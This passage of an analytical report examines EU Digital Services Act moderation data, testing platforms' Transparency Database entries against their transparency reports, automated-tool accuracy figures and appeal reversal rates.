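| YouTube, 21 July | Advertisements for "other restricted businesses" | Unclear |
| Pinterest, 21 August | More graphic violence, less pornography | None found |
| LinkedIn, 11 September | Comments under the category for civic discourse and elections | Likely, according to the researchers |
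| Facebook, 29 September | No difference | Unclear |
| YouTube, 30 September | Fraudulent advertisements, all recorded as manual decisions | None found |

None of these peaks fell in the last three weeks before the vote. TikTok's came four weeks before, when a platform might well purge fake accounts because of the election. TikTok might equally have caught a commercial spam network. In its statements, it cited accounts operating outside the platform's intended use, which fits both explanations.

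YouTube's July peak is almost as hard to interpret. Google's list of restricted businesses includes sellers of government documents and official services, which could involve voting papers, but the statements don't identify the type of business. YouTube's September peak resembles the one on 5 October 2023, when it also recorded a huge batch of advertising decisions as made without automation.

### The LinkedIn comments of 11 September

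LinkedIn's September peak is the only one the researchers could interpret with any confidence. LinkedIn mostly moderates advertisements, but on that day it acted on many comments. It recorded nearly all the decisions as manual and filed them under "negative effects on civic discourse or elections", a category platforms rarely use. If LinkedIn had chosen the catch-all category instead, the day would have looked much like TikTok's in May.

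The comments were also old. The researchers put the delay at about 45 days and trace the comments to mid-July, between the Parliament's election and the vote on the Commission's president. These figures don't quite match, because 45 days before 11 September is 28 July, ten days after that vote. Both could be right if 45 days is the average for everything LinkedIn moderated that day. If 78% of the decisions concerned comments from 15 July, 58 days earlier, and the rest concerned new content, the average would be about 45 days.

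The category doesn't identify the election, and there were several that summer. France finished electing its parliament on 7 July, Joe Biden withdrew from the US presidential race on 21 July, and Venezuela held a disputed presidential election on 28 July, exactly 45 days before LinkedIn acted. The language of the comments would help to tell these apart, but LinkedIn left that field and every other optional field blank.

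The comments might not have been about elections. LinkedIn's *Report March 2025* (2025), which the company filed under the EU's disinformation code, describes a single rule against false content that covers both election interference and false claims about vaccines. If LinkedIn puts everything it removes under this rule in the same database category, a batch of health misinformation would look the same. So the label supports the conclusion that LinkedIn removed a batch of comments it considered false and harmful to public debate. The link to the European elections depends on the timing, which is doubtful.

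It is also unknown why LinkedIn acted in September. The same report contains one small clue. LinkedIn sent only 106 items to outside fact-checkers worldwide in the second half of 2024, so its own reviewers must have judged most of the comments without outside help, unless many comments repeated the same few claims, so that one check could cover hundreds of copies. Such copying would also suggest a coordinated campaign that LinkedIn discovered late.

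The peak stood out partly because LinkedIn files relatively few moderation decisions. LinkedIn's *Report September 2025* (2025) lists 12,100 items that the company removed as misinformation on its own initiative from July to December 2024. That is about as many decisions as LinkedIn files in ten average days, and less than 0.5% of what TikTok files in one average day.

### How large a change would have to be

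TikTok's figures give an idea of what the trend analysis could have detected. In the four weeks up to and including the elections, TikTok removed over 2,600 items under its election rules and over 43,000 under its misinformation rules, according to its *How we kept our community safe during the 2024 European Parliament elections* (2024). That comes to about 1,600 removals a day, compared with the platform's average of 2.6 million statements a day. Doubling these removals, or stopping them entirely, would have changed TikTok's total by about 0.06%.

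Other platforms also reported few removals relative to their total statements. YouTube (2024) reported removing over 140 videos about the EU elections and terminating over 1,000 channels by 9 June. Together, these equal less than 1% of its statements on an average day. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, Meta removed over 170,000 advertisements in the EU under its misinformation policy in the first half of 2024. That is fewer than 1,000 a day, compared with 2.3 million daily statements from Facebook and Instagram.

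Much of what platforms did for the elections would not in itself produce statements. Meta gave 23 national election authorities a direct channel for reporting content, TikTok opened a control centre in Dublin, and YouTube displayed panels with voting information.

The lack of a visible change therefore does not show whether platforms did a great deal or nothing. The researchers accept that platforms may have taken measures the database does not record, that its broad categories may have hidden a change, or that there may have been little to moderate. They doubt that platforms saw no need to act, because the risk assessments describe dedicated teams and new automated tools. Outside monitors also documented conspiracy theories and false claims of electoral fraud across the major platforms, and the European Commission opened formal proceedings against Facebook, Instagram and X over risks to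 elections and public debate. But the trend analysis could not have shown which explanation was right, because it combined all statements, and nearly all of them were unrelated to elections.

A more sensitive test would count only the statements in the category for civic discourse and elections, platform by platform, but a platform can file election misinformation under other categories. An auditor can check for this on TikTok using its published figures. If TikTok's statements for those four weeks include about 2,600 in the election category, the auditor could reasonably use that category to look for changes on the platform. An unchanged count would mean very little if the category held only 20.

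Large changes do show up in the totals, but they can be just as hard to interpret. Instagram averaged about 81,000 statements a day in the database's first 100 days and 1.23 million a day in the election study, about fifteen times as many. That increase is far larger than any change the researchers found within the study's eight months, but we can't tell from the counts alone whether Instagram was moderating more or recording more of its decisions.

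### The same problems a year later

The researchers also compared the last 100 days of their study period with the database's first 100 days, which Trujillo and colleagues had audited. The quality of the entries had barely improved. Platforms filled in every required field but almost none of the optional ones. TikTok, Facebook, Instagram and LinkedIn never used an optional field.

The average share of statements in the catch-all category "Scope of platform service" across the eight platforms fell from 42.7% to 41.0%. Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn and X used the category more, YouTube and Snapchat used it much less, and TikTok and Pinterest hardly changed. Shifts like these could look like drift in moderation even if platforms only changed how they categorize their decisions.

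X still marked 99% of its statements as manual and dated every decision to the day of the post. The researchers report that the small differences from the first period were not statistically significant (p = 0.99). A test on individual statements couldn't have given that result, because automated entries rose from none of 466,400 to about 1% of a quarter of a million, which is far too large a change to be chance. They probably ran the test on percentages. The percentages alone still support their conclusion that X's reporting had hardly changed.

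A small number of entries from Facebook and Pinterest appeared twice by mistake, with the same identifier and identical content in every field. Shahi and colleagues suspect a fault in the database itself. An auditor can delete the extra copies without losing any information.

TikTok, Facebook, Snapchat and LinkedIn also filed statements that dated the decision before the content was created. TikTok filed 12,010 of these on 10 May, the day of its mass suspension. They made up about 0.1% of its statements that day, which implies a total of roughly 12 million, more than four times its daily average. The platforms made these errors, but the database could have caught them all by rejecting any decision dated before its content.

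An error rate of 0.1% hardly affects a daily total, but it can matter a lot when an auditor filters the data. For example, an auditor studying TikTok's fastest decisions might sort the statements by delay and take the 10,000 shortest. The impossible entries have negative delays, so these errors would come first and make up the whole sample.

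## Instagram's transparency reports checked against its logged decisions

A platform's transparency report and its statements of reasons cover much of the same moderation, so an outsider can check one against the other. Sekwenz, Wagner and de Bruijn (2025), in *From Reports to Reality*, did this for Instagram with three checks:

- Internal consistency: whether the figures within one report add up.
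- External consistency: whether two records of the same activity agree.
- Historical consistency: whether a platform's successive reports are comparable.

Sekwenz and colleagues applied the checks to Instagram's first four reports under the Digital Services Act and found large discrepancies in all of them. Some of these shrink or reverse once we account for the different lengths of the reporting periods. Facebook's first report covers 25 April to 30 September 2023 (Meta, 2023), and Instagram's first report appears to cover the same 159 days. The second and third reports cover six months each. The fourth covers only October to December 2024, according to the references in *Counting without accountability* (2025), an analysis by the Berlin research institute HIIG. Sekwenz and colleagues don't mention the shorter period, and in one table they label the differences between reports as changes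 "from previous year".

### A total without a breakdown

In its first report, Instagram counted 76.3 million removals of non-advertising content in the EU. It divided 4.9 million of these among twelve categories, the largest being hate speech (1.5 million) and violence and incitement (1.2 million). The other 71.4 million, or 94% of the total, have no category.

Meta labelled the total "including other violations", so the sum could be right, but a reader couldn't tell which rules Instagram was enforcing in 94% of cases.

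Most of the uncategorized removals in the first report were probably spam. Meta first listed spam as a category in the second report, where it made up 80% of removals, nearly all of them automated. In the first report, software made 99.4% of the uncategorized removals, compared with 85% of the categorized ones.

The gap was much smaller by the fourth report. Sekwenz and colleagues put it at 147,746 removals, but the figures in their table give 92,702, or 1.4% of the total. Two categories that they seem to have left out of their sum account for exactly the difference: cybersecurity, and suicide, self-injury and eating disorders.

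The researchers argue that the uncategorized removals contradict the EU's reporting template, which requires totals to equal the sum of their categories, but the template took effect only after the period these reports cover. Ernst & Young's auditors raised a similar objection under the rules that already applied. According to Meta (2024), they concluded in three findings that its transparency reports needed more information, such as a breakdown of moderation measures by type of violation.

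Meta said it was working on this, but the next report was still incomplete. Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Instagram* (2025), which covers January to June 2025, assigns 95% of removals to a category. It lists only two categories for account terminations, which leaves 6.4 million of them, or 15%, unexplained.

### Account terminations in two records

For the external check, Sekwenz and colleagues compared the number of accounts Instagram reported terminating with the number of terminations in the Transparency Database. Removals of posts would have been harder to compare because Article 17 exempts much spam from the database and Meta's reports combine removed advertisements from Facebook and Instagram. The categories are also hard to match. In its *Complaint against Meta Platforms Ireland Limited*, the German civil rights group GFF argues that Meta's statements of reasons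 are too generic. It cites a Der Spiegel analysis of Instagram's statements from October to December 2024, which found that 77.4% gave only a general violation of Meta's rules as the reason.

| Report | Days covered | Terminations reported | Terminations logged | Logged as a share of reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 159 | 9,506,546 | 109,919 | 1% |
| Second | 183 | 15,360,549 | 9,041,495 | 59% |
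| Third | 183 | 17,991,379 | 12,560,641 | 70% |
| Fourth | 92 | 18,462,723 | 23,721,798 | 128% |

The first row is very weak evidence about Instagram's record-keeping because the database existed for only the last six days of that report's period. At its average rate for the period, Instagram would have terminated about 359,000 accounts in those six days. It logged 110,000, which could reflect a slow start to logging.

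The second and third rows are better evidence of a real gap, because both records existed throughout. Part of the gap may be lawful, since Article 17 also exempts cases where the platform has no contact details for the user, and some of the terminated accounts may have been spam. Successful appeals could by themselves create a noticeable gap if Meta left restored accounts out of one record but not the other. Instagram restored 4.6 million accounts after complaints in the first half of 2025, about a tenth as many as it terminated.

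Exemptions can't explain the fourth row, where Instagram logged 5.3 million more terminations than it reported. The surplus is close to the 5.4 million terminations missing from the previous period, so Instagram may have made those decisions in the summer and filed them late, in the autumn.

Alternatively, the researchers may have counted the wrong months. They give exact dates for the second and third periods but not for the fourth. If they assumed the fourth also lasted six months, they compared statements from October 2024 to March 2025 with terminations from October to December 2024. Adding half the terminations from the following report would raise the reported figure to about 40 million. The logged share would then be 59%, the same as in the second period.

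The researchers may also have counted too many kinds of action. They note that Instagram's statements refer to "account restrictions", which could include temporary suspensions, while its reports refer to terminations. An auditor with a saved copy of the entries could test all three explanations by sorting the entries by decision date and counting only terminations.

The total number of statements is also in doubt. Sekwenz and colleagues report just over 58 million Instagram statements for the periods of the second to fourth reports. In their election study, Tessa and colleagues counted 300.8 million between March and October 2024, which falls entirely within those periods. At least one of these counts must be wrong or incomplete. Instagram reported about 30 million removals and terminations for April to September 2024, which is easier to reconcile with the smaller count. If the larger count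 is wrong, the fifteenfold rise in Instagram's daily statements since the database's first 100 days may not have happened.

### What Meta and its auditor said about the logs

Sekwenz and colleagues also looked for explanations in Meta's 2024 risk assessment for Instagram and in the Ernst & Young audit. They quote Meta as writing in the risk assessment that its reporting systems "are not always fully aligned across internal metrics and DSA templates". They report that Meta generates some of its statements afterwards from logs rather than directly from the moderation process.

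In passages the researchers quote, the auditors cite Instagram's "asynchronous logging systems" as an obstacle to checking whether its statements are complete, and write that Instagram lacks a "fully standardised process" for reconciling those statements with its transparency reports. According to the researchers, Ernst & Young didn't fully reconcile the two records itself or estimate how many entries were missing.

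If these quotations are accurate, they make late filing more plausible. But other accounts of the audit do not mention a problem with the logs. Meta's summary lists five findings of partial compliance, and none concerns the database. The summary doesn't establish that the logs were free of problems, because Meta has an interest in making it favourable and also says that the auditors reached no conclusion on 14 provisions that the Commission was investigating.

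Accounts of the auditors' comments on risk also seem to conflict. Sekwenz and colleagues cite the audit as criticizing how Meta tracks risks across its business. But according to Tech Policy Press' *Reading the Systemic Risk Assessments for Major Speech Platforms*, the auditors declined to assess most of the measures for identifying and reducing systemic risks. Both could be true, because an audit can contain remarks that don't lead to a formal conclusion. The quotations are still worth checking in the original documents, which Meta publishes under *Regulatory and Other Transparency Reports*.

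### Did Instagram remove less?

For the historical check, the researchers compared Instagram's total removals across reports. The total fell by 51% from the first report to the second, 67% from the second to the third, and 44% from the third to the fourth. The researchers conclude that these falls, which Meta didn't explain, make trends hard to interpret.

The totals are easier to interpret as daily averages with spam separated out. The table below groups uncategorized removals with spam because most of the uncategorized removals in the first report were probably spam.

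| Report | All removals per day | Spam and uncategorized | All other categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 480,000 | 449,000 | 31,000 |
| Second | 202,000 | 169,000 | 33,000 |
| Third | 66,000 | 35,000 | 31,000 |
| Fourth | 73,000 | 36,000 | 37,000 |
| Fifth | 79,000 | 42,000 | 37,000 |

Daily removals rose 11% in the fourth report, although total removals fell 44%. Hate speech removals fell only 2% per day, although their total fell by about half, from 1,450,002 to 716,246. The earlier falls also appear in the daily figures, but they come almost entirely from spam and uncategorized removals. Removals in the other categories stayed between 31,000 and 37,000 a day throughout.

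Even that small rise is partly due to new categories. The fourth report lists fraud, intellectual property, cybersecurity and adult sexual solicitation separately for the first time, which adds about 3,900 removals a day to the last column. Instagram may previously have counted these removals as uncategorized.

Merged categories can be more misleading. The third report has separate figures for drugs and firearms, together about 240 removals a day. The fourth has a single category for "restricted goods and services", with about 1,590 a day. Removals appear to rise more than sixfold if these are treated as the same category, but the share of removals that were automated also dropped from 75% to 17%. This suggests that the new category contains a lot of material that Instagram had previously counted elsewhere.

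### Less spam, looser enforcement or new counting

The fall in spam removals between the first and third reports remains unexplained. Users may have posted less spam, Instagram may have enforced its rules less strictly, or Meta may have changed how it counts. For example, if Meta started counting a thousand copies of the same spam comment as one item, its spam figures would fall sharply even if its software removed as much as before.

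Instagram may also have shifted toward fighting spam by terminating accounts. The number of accounts it reported terminating rose from about 60,000 to 98,000 a day between the first and third reports. If it caught more spammers before they posted, it would have had fewer posts to remove. This explanation is speculative, but removals can fall even as enforcement becomes stricter.

Prevalence, an estimate of how much of what users see breaks the rules, can help separate these explanations. If people post less rule-breaking content, both removals and prevalence should fall. If enforcement becomes looser, removals should fall and prevalence should rise. A new counting method should leave prevalence unchanged. This test works only if one of these changes at a time, because looser enforcement could cancel out the effect of fewer rule-breaking posts on prevalence.

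Meta described prevalence as relatively consistent across many types of violations in both *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2023* and *Integrity Reports, Fourth Quarter 2024* (2025). Consistent prevalence would fit a change in counting, but these summaries cover Meta's services in general and do not single out spam on Instagram in the EU. Enforcement can also affect the spam figures. In *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025*, Meta attributed a rise in Instagram's spam removals to adjustments in its detection technology.

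Meta could settle the question by recounting the removals from both periods with the same method. An auditor would still need samples of the posts to distinguish a drop in spam from looser enforcement.

Instagram's daily removals of violent and graphic content, one of the smaller categories, fell by 63% in the EU between the third and fourth reports. Meta said that the prevalence of such content on Instagram rose in the last quarter of 2024, the period of the fourth report, as the company adjusted its detection technology. Fewer removals and higher prevalence suggest that Instagram was missing more of this content.

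Nudity changed in the opposite direction. Daily removals rose by 32%, while Meta reported lower prevalence on both Facebook and Instagram and again attributed the change to its detection technology. That suggests stricter enforcement or better detection. Neither case is conclusive, because the removals are from the EU and Meta's prevalence figures are not specific to it. But both are more convincing signs of drift than the 44% fall in total removals, which disappears when we compare removals per day.

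## Eight platforms' first standardised reports checked against the database

Some of the problems with Instagram's early reports arose because Meta could choose its own categories. The EU ended much of that freedom on 1 July 2025, when the templates in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) began to apply. Trujillo and colleagues compared eight social media platforms' first reports in the new format with the 630.27 million statements of reasons that those platforms sent to the Transparency Database in the second half of 2025. At Facebook, Instagram and Pinterest, the two records matched to within 10% on own-initiative actions. At YouTube, they differed by a factor of about 180 for user content.

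### What the 2024 regulation standardised

Very large online platforms now report on the same half-years, January to June and July to December. They publish their reports in a machine-readable format within two months of the end of each period and keep every version online for at least five years. The reports use the same categories and keywords as the database. According to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026), this allows large-scale consistency checks between the reports and the database.

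The regulation also defines several of the numbers. An action counts as own-initiative if it didn't follow an order from a national authority or a notice under Article 16. A complaint has four possible outcomes: the platform upholds its decision, reverses it, partially reverses it, or never reaches a new decision, for instance because the user withdrew the complaint. Platforms must also report the accuracy, precision and recall of their automated tools. The regulation doesn't specify formulas or a sample for these measures, but it requires each platform to describe its own method.

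Two requirements in the written part of the report could help researchers test for drift. A platform must explain any substantive change in how it counts, which might have shown why Instagram's spam removals fell so sharply in its earlier reports. It must also give a measure of exposure, such as the share of all views that went to rule-breaking content.

One column is ambiguous. Its heading covers measures "taken after detection with solely automated means", while the instructions cover measures taken "solely using automated means". If software finds a post and a person removes it, the removal fits the heading but not the instructions.

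Some platforms filled in the templates incorrectly, which makes automatic checks harder. TikTok used country codes for seven languages, so Irish appeared as "ie" instead of "ga". YouTube linked to a PDF instead of entering its user numbers. The PDF lists 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, a country of 18 million people. Even after adding every business and a month's worth of foreign tourists to the population, Trujillo and colleagues got only 28.5 million possible users. Google said its limited tracking of people across devices may cause overcounting, although the figures refer to signed-in users. Estimates of YouTube's actions per user may therefore be unreliable.

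Platforms may also replace a report to correct errors, as long as they mark the new version. Snap, the company behind Snapchat, released its *European Union DSA Transparency Report (Version 2.0)* (2026) on 1 April, about a month after the first version. An auditor should save both, because a mismatch between the first version and the database could disappear in the second.

### Own-initiative actions in the two records

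The main comparison covers actions that platforms took on their own initiative to enforce their terms and conditions. These make up almost all the statements from Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest and TikTok.

| Platform | In the database (millions) | In the report (millions) | "Log-odds" | Reported actions per logged action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.87 | 171.81 | −0.068 | 0.93 |
| Instagram | 53.09 | 55.92 | +0.052 | 1.05 |
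| LinkedIn | 0.15 | 4.01 | +3.299 | 27 |
| Pinterest | 168.57 | 184.34 | +0.089 | 1.09 |
| Snapchat | 0.69 | 19.79 | +3.357 | 29 |
| TikTok | 169.18 | 258.69 | +0.425 | 1.53 |
| X | None | 20.87 | – | – |
| YouTube, user content | 0.17 | 29.95 | +5.186 | 179 |
| YouTube, ads | 48.98 | 48.25 | −0.015 | 0.99 |

The values that Trujillo and colleagues call "log-odds" match the natural logarithm of the reported count divided by the logged count. For TikTok:

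ln(258.69 / 169.18) = ln(1.529) = 0.425

TikTok therefore reported 53% more actions than it logged. A value of zero means that the counts are equal, and a negative value means that the database contains more actions than the report. The scale compresses large differences. YouTube's value of 5.186 is about twelve times TikTok's 0.425, but it means that YouTube reported 179 actions for every one it logged.

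YouTube's reported and logged counts for ads differ by only 1.5%, so the company can evidently keep matching records of the same activity. For user content, however, it reported almost 30 million actions and logged about 170,000. An auditor who added the rows for ads and user content together would find 78.2 million reported actions and 49.2 million logged ones, a ratio of 1.6, and could easily overlook that nearly all the actions on user content are missing from the database.

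The spam exemption applies to the database but not to the reports, so the two counts need not coincide, although Trujillo and colleagues write that in principle they should. The exemption might explain some or even most of the gaps at YouTube, LinkedIn and Snapchat, but an outsider can't subtract the spam because the template has no separate category for it.

The exemption does not explain well why X's actions are missing from the database. In 2023, spam and platform manipulation accounted for 95% of the actions X reported against accounts. If the same share applied to its 20.87 million actions in late 2025, about a million would still belong in the database, which contains none of them. The legal basis also differs between X's report and its statements in the database. X said it takes no own-initiative measures on grounds of illegality, but it cites illegality in all of those statements.

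Facebook has a small discrepancy in the other direction, with 7% more actions in the database than in its report. Spam can't explain a surplus of logged actions, but a different cut-off date or counting method could easily explain a gap of this size. Instagram's two totals also agree much better than its counts of account terminations did in earlier periods, although they measure different things.

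A report may match the database on totals but differ on details. The researchers also compared the share of own-initiative actions that involved automation, using Cohen's h, which runs from 0 for equal proportions to π for the largest possible difference. YouTube's ads scored 1.5, about the value that proportions of 100% and 54% would give. The template's ambiguous column may explain the difference, if YouTube counted ads that software found and employees then removed.

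### Actions that followed a notice

Actions prompted by outside notices are fewer, and their source should be easier to trace. Notices from trusted flaggers have their own columns.

| Platform | Article 16 notices, logged | Article 16 notices, reported | Trusted flaggers, logged | Trusted flaggers, reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 186,213 | 155,213 | 809 | 1,116 |
| Instagram | 81,599 | 89,275 | 208 | 476 |
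| LinkedIn | 24,570 | 484 | – | – |
| Pinterest | 335 | 1,362 | None | 362 |
| Snapchat | 1,755,538 | 2,961 | 390 | 407 |
| TikTok | 59,412 | 95,993 | 163 | 120 |
| X | None | 388,095 | None | 922 |
| YouTube | 210,933 | 418,761 | 1 | 84 |

Snapchat logged 593 times as many actions on Article 16 notices in the database as it counted in its report. It may classify ordinary user reports differently in the two records. A user's report that a snap breaks Snapchat's own rules is not necessarily a notice of illegal content. Snapchat could log the resulting action under Article 16 in the database but count it as own-initiative in its report. Its figures for trusted flaggers, which leave less room for confusion, are much closer, at 390 and 407.

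This explanation would account for little of Snapchat's other gap. Moving all 1.76 million notice-based statements into the own-initiative row would raise that row's logged total to about 2.4 million, only an eighth of the 19.79 million in the report.

X filed no statements under Article 16, but it filed about 220,000 that it attributed to an unspecified kind of notice. Some of these could record actions from X's report under another heading. Even if they all did, more than 40% of the report's 388,095 actions would still be missing from the database.

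The trusted flagger figures are small enough to check case by case. Under Article 22 of the Digital Services Act, trusted flaggers must publish yearly reports on the notices they submit and the action platforms took. An auditor could use these reports to find out whether YouTube acted on one notice or 84.

### Late and missing statements

Article 24(5) requires platforms to send their statements "without undue delay". LinkedIn and Snapchat filed every day, usually almost immediately after the decision, and YouTube usually took about a day. Facebook and Instagram missed two days at the end of July and caught up on 1 August. Pinterest filed nothing for 16 days in early October but cleared its backlog soon afterwards.

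TikTok filed nothing on 36 days and had a median delay of 17.6 days. X was the slowest, with a median delay of 30.9 days. It filed nothing on 52 of the first 56 days of the period, which ran from 1 July to 25 August, and didn't miss a day after that. However, the study dates the start of X's recovery to the end of July.

These gaps affect any study of drift. A chart of X's statements by filing date would make moderation appear to almost stop in July and August and then surge. Sorting by decision date avoids this but creates a false decline at the end of the chart, because X hasn't filed its latest decisions yet. If X's median delay still applied in December, someone who downloaded the data on 31 December would have only about half of the decisions X made at the start of that month. Waiting a few months before downloading is safest, as long as the download falls within the database's 18-month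 limit.

Late filing could also have distorted the comparison with the reports, because the researchers counted statements that arrived during the half-year. But it probably can't explain TikTok's gap of 89.5 million out of 258.7 million actions. At a steady rate of moderation, that would have required a backlog of about 64 days at the end of December and none at the end of June.

### What a mismatch leaves unknown

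Trujillo and colleagues caution that their comparison can't establish why the two records disagree or which is closer to the truth. TikTok, for example, may have left actions out of the database or counted actions more broadly in its report. A platform that removes a video and suspends its uploader could file one statement but report two measures.

The comparison also can't reveal actions that a platform left out of both records, and two matching totals can share the same error. Pinterest's totals agree well, but the researchers find its volume strange. It filed about two statements per user in six months, twice TikTok's figure and four times the figure they had found for Pinterest in the database's early data. The early figure covered only 100 days, so the daily rate roughly doubled. If Pinterest now counts each copy of an image as a separate action, it may do so in both records, and comparing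 them would not expose the change.

The platforms' explanations mostly concern how they classify actions. LinkedIn and Pinterest said they report content that breaks both the law and their rules as a violation of their terms. Snapchat and TikTok said they base all their own-initiative actions on their terms, although TikTok logged more than a hundred as illegal content. This explains why the illegal content category is nearly empty, but not why the totals differ. X's report was much more complete than its database entries, and Trujillo and colleagues suspect that separate teams prepare the two records.

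They repeat their earlier call for clearer definitions of automation. They also recommend controlled ways for platforms to report data that doesn't fit the template, and automatic validation before publication. Validation would catch errors such as those in TikTok's country codes. Because the Commission runs the database, it could also automatically question a platform about a report whose totals are 180 times the logged ones.

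The European Commission discussed these problems with the largest platforms, search engines and national regulators on 2 December 2026. *Workshop on transparency obligations for content moderation under the Digital Services Act* reports that participants discussed the report format, category labels, data quality and inconsistencies between the two records. They said they were committed to publishing the most accurate data possible, but the account mentions no agreed changes or deadlines. It also describes the database as a way to follow decisions "almost in real time", which fits LinkedIn and Snapchat much better than X.

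### How a system can be 99% accurate and miss nearly everything

The reports also contain the platforms' own scores for their automated tools. Accuracy is the share of all decisions that were right, including decisions to leave a post alone. The last column below, which is not from the reports, gives the share of items in the sample that must have broken the rules if a platform calculated all three scores from the same sample.

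| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.52 | At most about 1% |
| Instagram | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.73 | At most about 2% |
| LinkedIn | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.87 | About 7% |
| Pinterest | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | About 74% |
| Snapchat | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.95 | Impossible |
| TikTok | 0.918 | 0.976 | 0.938 | About 96% |
| X | 0.9884 | 0.9980 | 0.9865 | About 75% |
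| YouTube, user content | 0.9892 | 0.8635 | 0.0015 | About 1.1% |
| YouTube, ads | 0.9770 | 0.9627 | 0.9996 | About 59% |

YouTube's software was right about user content 98.92% of the time, but its recall was 0.0015, meaning that it caught only 15 of every 10,000 violations. Accuracy can be high despite such low recall when violations are rare. If a million items included 10,800 violations, the software would flag about 19 items, 16 of them correctly. It would miss nearly 10,800 violations but correctly leave alone about 989,200 items that broke no rules. A program that never flagged anything would also be 98.92% accurate.

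The three scores together imply the base rate:

base rate = (1 − accuracy) / (1 − 2 × recall + recall / precision)

The numerator is the share of all decisions that were wrong. The denominator is the number of mistakes per rule-breaking item, which is the sum of missed violations (1 − recall) and false alarms (recall / precision − recall). For YouTube, this gives 0.0108 / 0.9987, or about 1.1%.

In a random sample of ordinary posts, it is plausible that around 1% break the rules, and the scores for Facebook and Instagram are also consistent with that rate. Facebook's accuracy rounds to 100% even though its software misses 48% of violations. TikTok's scores would require a sample made up almost entirely of rule-breaking content. Snapchat's three scores can't all come from one sample, because its precision and recall imply an accuracy of at least 88%, which is higher than the accuracy it reported.

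According to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*, TikTok's software dealt with 93.8% of violating content without prior human review, and 97.6% of its automated decisions proved accurate. These percentages match TikTok's recall and precision, respectively. TikTok's "recall" is therefore probably the automated share of the violations it found. Undetected violations wouldn't lower this figure, so TikTok's 0.938 can't be compared with Facebook's 0.52.

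YouTube's recall probably also has an unusual definition. If software alone had taken just a tenth of the 29.95 million reported actions on user content, YouTube's scores would imply about 1.7 billion violations in about 160 billion uploaded items. That is more than 300 items in six months for each of the 479 million monthly users YouTube reports in the EU, most of whom presumably watch far more than they post. YouTube might count a violation as caught only if software removed it without human involvement, or the recall score might describe a single tool.

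Scores from before and after the template are also hard to compare. TikTok (2025) reported 99.2% accuracy for the first half of 2025, and the new report gives 91.8% for the second half, so the reported error rate rose tenfold, from 0.8% to 8.2%. TikTok may have changed how it calculates the score when it adopted the template. The content also changed, because TikTok included comments in its removals for the first time, and removals rose from about 27.8 million to about 112 million. The fall in accuracy and the rise in removals would both look like drift to someone who had only the headline figures.

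### What appeals add

When a platform reverses a decision after a complaint, it is usually admitting a mistake. Before the template existed, X's *DSA Transparency Report* used the numbers of appeals and successful appeals to indicate its possible error rate. These figures are now available for most large platforms. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), platforms had reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed internally.

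Reversal rates differ widely between platforms. *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, a blog analysis of the reports for the second half of 2025, puts the combined rate at 39.1% of 45.3 million complaints, counting partial reversals. TikTok reversed 46.2%, Snapchat 11.8% and YouTube 9.6%.

TikTok's 46.2% reversal rate covers only the decisions users chose to appeal, so it doesn't show how much of its moderation was wrong. Suppose two platforms each remove 1,000 posts, 50 of them wrongly, and 20 of the 50 wronged users appeal. On the first platform, 19 users whose posts did break the rules also appeal. On the second, where appealing is easier, 190 do. If both platforms judge every appeal correctly, the first reverses 20 of 39 decisions (51%) and the second 20 of 210 (9.5%), though 5% of removals were wrong on both. YouTube may resemble the second platform, since it issued about 1.5 million suspensions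 for manifestly unfounded complaints in the half-year, according to the same analysis.

Dividing reversals by all actions is more informative, because it gives a rough minimum for the error rate. TikTok reversed its decision in 46.2% of 15.4 million complaints. That is about 7.1 million reversals, or 2.8% of the own-initiative actions it reported. This is slightly more than the 2.4% error rate implied by its precision, and some users with good grounds probably never complained. The comparison is approximate, because some complaints concerned decisions from before July or TikTok's refusal to act on a notice.

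A reversal does not always indicate a mistake. Snap's *Aontas Eorpach* (2026), the Irish-language version of its EU transparency page, covers the company's scanning for child sexual abuse images in 2025. Snap took action 61,774 times, received 12,246 appeals and overturned 1,012 decisions, or 8.3% of appeals and 1.6% of actions. Snap notes that it may overturn a decision that was correct at the time if its policy has since changed, so some of the 1,012 may not have been mistakes.

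Appeals by people whose posts were removed contain almost no information about missed violations. People who reported a post can complain when the platform leaves it up, but posts that were never reported produce no such complaints. Appeals can therefore supplement the figures for precision but can't replace an estimate of recall. The DSA Observatory's *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* quotes a 2019 report for Facebook in which independent experts recommended publishing reversal rates but warned that these rates "should not stand in as the sole public metric of accuracy".

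Outside settlement bodies are more independent than the platforms' own reviewers, but they see an even smaller selection of cases. The Commission reports that they overturned the platform's decision in 52% of closed cases about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025. *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* reports that 85.5% of their 7,770 decisions across all very large platforms went against the platform in the second half. The two figures cover different sets of platforms, so the increase is not good evidence that moderation got worse. Platforms also decided about 3,000 internal complaints for every outside dispute, and the few users who take a dispute to an outside body may have unusually strong cases.

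Meta's reversal rates may soon change even if its moderation software makes the same mistakes as before. On 30 November 2026, the European Commission legally bound Meta to its commitments to provide easily accessible complaint and reporting systems on Facebook and Instagram, according to the Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*. Meta has four months to implement them. If more users then appeal, including many with weak cases, the rates could fall in 2027.

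## Testing for unequal treatment by country and language in the EU data

Moderation software usually works best in languages with plenty of training material, so it may make more mistakes with posts in languages such as Maltese or Latvian. The EU data offer two ways to investigate this. Each statement of reasons in the Transparency Database lists the countries where the restriction applies, and the largest platforms' transparency reports must give the accuracy of their automated tools by language.

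### Where the restrictions apply

In *Trading nuance for scale?*, Papaevangelou and Votta (2025) analysed the 439 million statements that eight social media platforms filed between 25 September 2023 and 25 January 2024. They compared territories by the automation fields, the delay between posting and decision, and the number of statements per monthly user of each platform. They also wanted to compare languages, but none of the platforms had filled in the language field.

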